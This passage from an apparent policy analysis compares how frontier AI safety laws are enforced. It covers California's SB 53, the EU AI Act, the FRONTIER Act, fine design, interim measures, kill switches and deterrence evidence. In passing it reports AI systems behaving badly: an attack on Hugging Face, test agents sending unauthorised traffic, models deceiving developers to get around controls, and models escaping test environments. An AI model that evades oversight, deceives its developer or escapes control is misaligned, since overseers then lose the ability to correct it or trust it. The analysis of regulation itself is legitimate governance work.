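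American authorities are asking questions about the same companies. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on the day of Virkkunen's speech. This makes it harder to portray the European inquiry as an attack on American business, which is how the Justice Department portrayed the Digital Services Act.

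### What SB 53 requires

California's law leaves more to the companies. Its main duties fall on *large frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risk, which means an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A developer may not make misleading statements about its compliance.

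It must also publish a safety report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it must not punish employees who report serious dangers. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face may therefore not have qualified, although it alarmed officials in Brussels.

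SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The law does not give the state the power to evaluate a model or keep it off the market.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a rule the company wrote itself

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, the document that SB 53 makes binding. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without them.

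OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests and its internal experts' judgement showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that the safety report published with the model had clarified it.

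Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already had the world's highest scores on benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot definitively measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

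The dispute depends on three questions: what the framework required on the day of the release, whether the evidence showed that the model lacked autonomy (if autonomy was part of the condition), and whether a company can settle the meaning of its own rule in a document it publishes on the same day as the product. OpenAI's position is weakest on the third. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could have easily and lawfully removed the ambiguity before the release, and then nobody could have accused it of breaking its word.

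Even so, OpenAI's conduct looks more like a disputed reading of the law than a test of the attorney general. The company published its interpretation where critics could find it and did not deny that the law applied. It may also be protected from the ban on misleading statements, which exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception.

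California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has the power to resolve the matter. His office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Confidentiality protects a company that may be innocent. But other developers know that OpenAI released the model and explained itself afterwards, and unless the office sues or publishes its reasons for not suing, they cannot tell whether it accepted OpenAI's reading or never looked into it.

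The allegation also suggests that developers might respond to SB 53, without breaking it, by writing vague safety plans. Cautious lawyers will advise this if a precise promise can lead to a penalty and a vague one can't. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the law's floor low because a company need only choose a safety plan, describe it honestly and follow it. Excusing a company because its plan is ambiguous would lower that floor further. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and treating safety plans similarly would give developers a reason to write clearly.

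Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, so they have to rely on other laws. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Like the NAACP's case against xAI, the suit can go ahead whatever the state's enforcers decide.

### Both ceilings against revenue

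The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, while California's is fixed at $1 million per violation. The table compares them at four levels of annual revenue. It uses OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue and bases Alphabet's on Christoph's estimate that 3% of its turnover would exceed €9 billion.

| Annual revenue | EU maximum | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time taken to earn $1 million |
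|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (SB 53's threshold) | €15 million | 0.2% | 18 hours |
| $13 billion (OpenAI in 2025) | $390 million | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
| $100 billion (hypothetical) | $3 billion | 0.001% | 5 minutes |
| More than €300 billion (Alphabet) | More than €9 billion | Less than 0.0004% | Less than 2 minutes |

Even a small gain from a breach can exceed California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Suppose that skipping a safeguard lets a company with $13 billion in annual revenue release a model one week earlier, raising that week's revenue by 1%. The company gains $2.5 million, so a $1 million penalty would not deter it even if the penalty were certain. The attorney general could allege several violations, as the NAACP does over xAI's turbines, but would need 390 of them to reach the EU's maximum for the same company.

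The EU AI Act's maximum fine is high enough to deter a much larger breach. A fine of 3% of annual turnover cancels a gain of 1% of revenue a year for three years, or for 18 months if the company expects only a 50% chance of having to pay. But the maximum is half that of the Digital Services Act, and the Commission's first fine under that law was probably well below the limit. The AI Office may be just as cautious in its first case.

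Delay raises the maximum fine for companies growing this fast, because the Commission calculates the ceiling from turnover in the previous financial year. If a developer's revenue doubles every year, a decision two years later has a ceiling four times as high. A developer that stalls still keeps its gains in the meantime, but it also risks a larger fine, unlike in the worked example, where the fine was fixed. Under SB 53, the same growth makes the penalty smaller relative to revenue each year.

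Frontier AI developers probably most want to avoid an order that keeps a model off the European market, since it would stop sales there and let competitors take their customers. The Commission might hesitate to give such an order, because European businesses would lose a tool they use and the US government would object. The threat is most credible for a new model that nobody in Europe depends on yet.

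### Washington's attempts to override state laws

A developer that expects SB 53 to disappear has less reason to obey it. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed the ban as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from those states and called for a national law that would override conflicting state rules. A president cannot cancel a state statute by order. Only Congress or a court can set one aside, so SB 53 took effect as planned a few weeks later.

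Supporters of *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides state law, have a reasonable argument. A model is the same in every state, and a developer that must satisfy 50 legislatures may spend more on paperwork than on safety. California can in effect set policy for the whole country because so many developers are based there. The argument is strongest when Congress offers a national standard in exchange, but the 2025 ban on state rules would have put nothing comparable in their place. SB 53 is also less demanding than the EU's rules, and developers that already publish safety frameworks for Europe can reuse much of the work.

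Opponents of SB 53 could also challenge it in court on free speech grounds. In 2024, in a case brought by X, a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law requiring social networks to report on how they moderate content probably violated the right to free speech. A developer could likewise argue that SB 53 forces it to speak about catastrophic risks. The comparison is imperfect, because reports about a product's dangers look more like ordinary safety disclosure than reports about which opinions a platform removes do.

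Companies must still obey SB 53 now, but the expected penalty for a breach is lower because a federal law or court ruling could override the statute before the attorney general's case ends. Platforms in Australia can hope for a similar reprieve because Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the country's duty of care. In California, delay would save a developer little money because the penalty is so small, but a developer that wants to avoid a public finding that it broke its own safety promises may still think delay worth the expense.

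## Design choices that make enforcement credible

California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than OpenAI earns in an hour. The EU can fine a developer far more but has not yet done so. In the earlier cases, the size of the maximum penalty mattered no more than how long the proceedings took and when the firm had to pay. Lawmakers settle both when they write a law, and frontier AI changes which design choices matter most.

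### What is different about frontier AI

Very few companies train frontier models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, as saying that the bill, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, covers only a "handful of companies". Each company can follow every case against the others, so a single sanction or retreat by a regulator can change what the whole industry expects.

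Enforcement against one AI developer may have influenced another in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the public market. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and the broad launch had to wait for official approval in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said only that it was working with the government, so its motive is uncertain.

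Developers also release new models much faster than regulators decide cases. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.6 in June, while the European Commission took almost two years to fine X. Orders therefore need to cover both the model that prompted the case and the developer's practices, such as how it tests models before release.

Some harms would be larger than any fine a company could pay. Suppose a company worth €100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing €10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is €100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only €1 billion. If it cares only about money, it will take the risk for any larger profit. A regulator therefore has to penalise missing precautions, such as a skipped test, before anyone is hurt, even though the breach will look minor at that stage. *Regulating autonomous and agentic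 AI* (2026) points out that governance can only reduce risk, not remove it, which makes it hard for regulators to justify severe penalties for isolated failures.

Regulators also depend on the companies to learn what went wrong. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their test agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four incidents. No outside agency could have found these incidents without the companies' records.

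Governments want AI developers to succeed. They use the companies' models, and some also depend on the companies for investment and taxes, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A developer may therefore doubt that its government would allow a severe sanction, as xAI could when the Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit over its turbines. But the companies may also benefit from a firm regulator. Their leaders said in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that expects its rivals to follow a safety rule has less reason to break it.

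### Payment or a guarantee during an appeal

A company gains little from a slow court if it must pay its fine before the court rules. X had three months to pay its €120 million fine or provide a guarantee, whereas Irish law lets a company keep the money until a court confirms the fine.

For the hypothetical firm in the deterrence section, a 50% chance of paying €200 million after three years cost about €74 million. If the firm had to pay immediately and got the money back without interest if it won, its expected cost would rise to €126 million, but it would still gain €360 million from the breach. Early payment therefore discourages appeals made for delay more than it discourages the breach itself. It also doesn't stop companies from appealing, as X's lawsuit shows.

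Early payment is unfair to a company that turns out to be right. Luxembourg's court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine about four and a half years after the regulator imposed it. If Amazon had paid at the start and received no interest, the delay would have cost it about €270 million at the same discount rate. Interest on refunds would reduce that cost. A bank guarantee is less of a burden because the company pays the bank a fee and keeps its cash, which matters to an AI developer that spends more than it earns.

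### Penalties that keep growing

A penalty that grows daily without a low cap keeps raising the cost of refusal. In the Netherlands, Apple's penalty payments reached their maximum after ten weeks, which ended that pressure. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would set a maximum of $1 million per violation, the same as in California, but would count each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation. One breach lasting a year could cost $365 million. That is about 2.8% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, close to the EU's 3% ceiling, but only about 0.1% of Alphabet's.

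The same bill is much weaker on registration. A large developer would have to file a statement of its owners and contacts before developing or operating a frontier model, but the specific penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day. A company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue would bring in enough to cover a year of these penalties in two and a half hours. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, which would be the more serious threat.

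A low penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents often collected their children after the 4 p.m. closing time, and a teacher had to stay with them. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

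| Period | Late arrivals per centre per week, with fine | Centres without a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher until the fine let them buy her time. The fine of ten shekels was roughly what a babysitter charged for half an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. The other is that parents concluded from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and tested how late they could be. The contract had not mentioned lateness, so before the fine they could fear that the centre might eventually expel a child.

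The guilt explanation probably applies less to a company with a legal department. The information explanation applies well to a new AI regulator, whose first sanction will be the best available evidence of how far it is willing to go. The analogy is imperfect because an AI law states its maximum penalty in advance, which the Haifa contract did not. But companies still have to guess how much of that maximum the regulator will use. The Commission would have left less room for the mistake made in Haifa if it had stated how much it reduced X's fine because the law was new, and ruled out that reduction in later cases.

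The Haifa researchers thought a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Lateness fell in a French city that later fined late parents, but it had risen in Haifa. The French city scaled the fine to the delay and the parents' income, explained the burden on staff, and could exclude a child as a last resort.

Penalties that grow over time also put pressure on innocent companies. A developer with a good argument about an unclear rule may give in because it cannot afford to wait for a judge. A court can prevent this by pausing the penalty when the company shows a strong case, which is the test Irish courts now apply to orders protecting many users. Penalties can also grow with repeated violations instead of with time. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue.

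### Interim measures

An interim measure limits what a company can gain, and the damage it can do, while the case is open. This matters most when a model could cause harm within days. The Commission's July 2026 regulation provides for such orders against AI models, though a company might dispute the regulation's legal basis.

A regulator issues an interim order before it has proved its case, and a mistaken order could hurt a company more than a correct final decision. A 30-day suspension of every product would cost a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue about $1.1 billion, nearly three times the EU's maximum fine. Delaying one unreleased model would cost much less, so regulators have good reason to act before launch.

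Anthropic suggests allowing provisional remedies when a catastrophe is imminent and reversing them after a set period unless a court upholds them. The agency would have to prepare its evidence quickly, and the company would not have to sue to get the remedy lifted. A House bill goes further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

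Regulators also have to know that a shutdown works. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to show that someone has used the power to stop a system, or tested it under independent observation, and otherwise to admit that nobody has. A regulator could run such a test with each developer before any emergency. The regulator would learn whom to call and how long a shutdown takes, and the developer would learn that the regulator had prepared to order one.

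### A representative and money within reach

A regulator can contact a developer through a local representative and collect fines from a deposit. The AI Act requires a representative but not a deposit. The FRONTIER Act would require three named contacts and a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held developer. Ownership records would help a regulator that wants to hold a parent company liable, as the Commission did with Musk's companies.

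American coal mining companies have to post a bond before they dig, to pay for restoring the land. None of the platform or AI laws in the earlier cases requires a deposit, but a frontier AI developer could be required to deposit money or provide a guarantee before selling a model. With such a rule, Greece could have collected its fine on Clearview, if Clearview had wanted to sell there. Brazil could have taken X's fines from its deposit instead of seizing Starlink's money, which would have spared SpaceX's other investors.

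A deposit works only on companies that want access to the market, and it burdens some more than others. A large developer can borrow the money cheaply, while a young competitor or the maker of an open-source model might stay away. Lawmakers could limit this by setting the deposit as a share of local revenue, though a company new to the market would then owe little. Requiring a local representative raises a different concern, because a government that can arrest a company's local employee can also threaten to do so over speech, as X said Brazil did.

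### Executives who answer personally

Shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, and the manager who took the risk may still get a bonus. Personal liability gives that manager more to lose. British financial regulation already holds senior managers personally liable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that firms must report breaches of conduct rules to the Financial Conduct Authority, which can penalise the individuals.

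Proposals for frontier AI mostly go no further than identifying who is responsible. Anthropic's framework would have each developer name the officer mainly accountable for its safety plan. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person responsible for every consequential decision, with a record of who challenged it and what happened to the objection. Such a record could also help a regulator tell a sincere legal mistake from a deliberate test of its resolve.

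Harsh personal penalties could make managers avoid responsibility. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such managers to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing very sick patients. They propose judging the decision rather than the outcome. A manager who disclosed the evidence and answered a warning in writing would have a defence even if the model later caused harm, but one who ignored the warning would not. Personal liability has the same geographical limit as a fine, as the Clearview case showed.

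### Licences and conditions on market access

When a regulator can only punish a company after a violation, a slow procedure benefits the company. A licence requirement reverses this, because the company earns nothing until the regulator approves. It works only if companies wait for approval, which xAI did not do with its turbines in Mississippi.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a licensing scheme in which only developers that accept oversight could train potentially risky models, and access to the newest AI chips could depend on taking part. A developer without those chips would struggle to train a frontier model in secret, so the scheme relies less on catching violations. However, it requires governments to control where the chips go.

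The American export controls were a rougher version of this kind of power. The Center for American Progress says they were effectively a licensing system, although an executive order of 2 June had said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The government kept its standards for releasing models secret. The Center warns that the government could approve a product from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a competitor's, or give one political party early access. These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders could not detect them without published rules.

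The think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power for this, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic, which lost access to the market under the export controls, proposes that the agency be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, and be required to treat models of equal capability alike. These limits would also make the threat of enforcement more credible. A developer that believes an agency punishes political enemies will focus on staying on good terms with the government instead of following the rule.

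### Publicity

Two field studies have measured how firms react when a regulator sanctions another firm. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit limiting its discharges of two water pollutants, which it reported monthly. The mills committed 423 violations, and regulators issued 24 fines averaging $48,000. The study compared violations before and after fines, controlling for differences between mills and states.

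In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% at all the mills in the same state. The effect shrank to about 27% in the second year. The fined mill improved hardly more than its neighbours, so nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation. Shimshack and Ward also estimated that a 1% larger fine reduced violations by only about 0.11% more, which implies that doubling the fine would have reduced them by about 7%. Their figures come from only eight of the 23 authorities, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

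This result is encouraging for a regulator of a few AI companies that watch one another closely, because a single fine could change the behaviour of all of them. Whether the regulator imposes a fine may matter more than how large it is. But the mills had clear numerical limits and little to gain from exceeding them. A reputation for imposing $48,000 fines would hardly influence a developer that could earn millions by releasing a model a week early. The mills' reports were also probably honest, partly because employees could go to prison for falsifying them. A regulator that learns of AI incidents only when a company chooses to report them can detect and punish fewer violations.

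Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the effect of publicizing penalties. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about employers whose penalties reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Employers just above and just below the cutoff had committed similar violations, so Johnson could treat the press releases near it as almost random.

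After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) adds that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, so the neighbours improved more than if OSHA had inspected them. The effects of a press release extended up to 50 kilometres. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

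The effect depended on who could use the information. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) noted that it was larger where local newspapers were strong and much larger where unions were strong. According to the American Economic Association's summary, there was no improvement where unions were weak. Frontier AI companies have few unions, but they have employees whom competitors would like to hire. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September 2026, saying that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". A published finding that a company had broken a safety rule might prompt others to leave.

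A press release would probably have less extra effect on these companies, because journalists already cover them every day. A regulator could instead publish what journalists cannot find out, such as a reasoned finding, a payment record like the Irish regulator's, or an explanation of why it closed a case. The main drawback is that a finding damages a company's reputation immediately while a successful appeal repairs it slowly, so it would be fairer to publish the appeal and its result with equal prominence. Some evidence must also stay secret, since a detailed account of how a model escaped could help another model escape.

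### Expert staff

Regulators need experts to notice a breach and to win the case. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that much of the public expertise on frontier AI sits in bodies that cannot penalise anyone. Sanctions therefore depend on another authority acting on those bodies' findings. The EU's AI Office has the power to penalise but lacks staff, and Christoph observes that the Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act could draw on the Commission's long experience in competition cases.

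Credible enforcement depends partly on money. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Half of that would pay for 125 specialists for three years at $400,000 a year each, about three times as many as supervise frontier models in Brussels.

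The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside assessor, give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and let it report to the government at least every six months. The assessor would send each report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. But the developer would choose and pay the assessor, which would give the assessor a reason to be lenient. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Government specialists avoid that conflict but may have a different one if they hope to work for the companies later.

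### Settlements for firms that cooperate

Settlements save time, which is especially valuable when models change every few months. Both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act allow settlements.

A regulator could accept lower fines in settlements instead of settling every case without one, because there is little evidence that settlements without a fine deter other firms. Regulators of American mills took 44 formal actions that involved no money, including notices of non-compliance and consent orders (agreements to fix a problem). Shimshack and Ward found no effect from these actions on the mill concerned or on its neighbours. With only 44 cases, they might have missed a small effect, and a promise backed by a fine of up to 6% of turnover is stronger than a notice.

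Frontier AI gives regulators another reason to reward cooperation, because the first report of an incident usually comes from the company. The FRONTIER Act would require that report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, even if nobody is hurt. A developer could respond by training models not to try to escape, which would be good, or it could stop looking carefully for escapes. Making failure to monitor a breach in itself would discourage the second response.

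### Proposals for frontier AI and the replies to them

American proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly on whether the government should be able to stop a model. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, drafted a statute in 2025 that relies on transparency from the largest developers. He argues that a patchwork of state rules on how companies design, train and test models slows innovation and hurts start-ups. Anthropic's earlier proposal also relied mostly on disclosure, with penalties for false statements, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. By June 2026 the company was suggesting ways to ban deployment.

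The House discussion draft of June 2026 combined daily penalties with private audits and suspended some state laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little to counter "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out that the audits would come after training and that no federal agency could veto a release. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). They had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

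| Proposal | Main sanction | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None before release |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Penalties that scale with global revenue and rise with repetition | Options include a ban on new models until the company corrects its violations |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Court injunction to enforce the law's duties |
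| "Kill switch" bill, July 2026 | Shutdown order | Homeland Security, in certain emergencies |
| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Not settled | Government could block a release, subject to challenge in federal court |

Critics have questioned Anthropic's motives and its thresholds. Fudan University in Shanghai, responding to a policy essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that his proposals overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. This is a fair reason for scrutiny, since established companies can afford audits more easily than challengers can. However, the framework would exempt smaller developers, and a deployment ban would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that a later bill the company proposed applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and that the Commerce Department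 would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. The threshold resembles California's. Relying on one agency simplifies the rules, but a developer would have to persuade or outlast only one set of officials.

Other lawmakers would rely less on agencies. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Private lawsuits continue even when officials lose interest, as xAI found in Mississippi. They are least useful against the harm that worries safety advocates most, because victims can sue only after it happens and the company may be unable to pay.

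### The case against harsher enforcement

Heavy penalties are hard to defend when nobody knows exactly what the rule requires. Experts disagree about how to measure whether a model could escape control, and OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what OpenAI's own safety plan meant. A cautious company might delay a useful model because it cannot tell where the limit is. Official guidance helps, but it can also weaken the rule. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that regulators often treat a company that followed their guidance more leniently, so a duty that looks absolute becomes closer to one of due diligence. That may be the right standard for a new technology if the guidance keeps up with the models.

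Higher fines make mistaken findings more costly for the companies wrongly punished. Deterring the hypothetical firm took a fine of 2.7 times its gain, and a company that did nothing wrong but lost its appeal would pay the same amount. Faster cases let the regulator deter with smaller fines, so its errors do less damage and companies benefit less from delay.

Harsher enforcement could also end the cooperation regulators depend on. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their test incidents themselves, and developers have let outside evaluators see models before release. Lawyers will advise against both if whatever a company shares becomes evidence for a fine. This concern is weaker for disclosures the law requires, but a regulator with few experts of its own relies on voluntary ones too.

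A developer may also leave the market. Some websites blocked British visitors after Ofcom fined them, and X closed its Brazilian office. A frontier AI company that withdrew from Europe would deprive European businesses of its models without removing the danger, since a model that escaped in California could still attack a European company. Withdrawal would cost the company its European revenue, so a threat to leave the EU is less believable than a threat to leave a small country. Smaller countries could reduce the risk of withdrawal by adopting similar rules together.

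Other governments may retaliate, as the United States did with visa restrictions after the X decision and sanctions on the Brazilian judge who suspended the platform. Regulators also face pressure at home. In later work on repeat violators, Shimshack and Ward (2019) list community, industry and political pressure among the indirect costs of imposing sanctions. An agency may rationally avoid a justified case because it expects to lose more in the political fight than it would gain in compliance. When a statute triggers penalties automatically, opponents have less to demand from the agency. They can still press the legislature to change the law, but that takes longer and happens in public.
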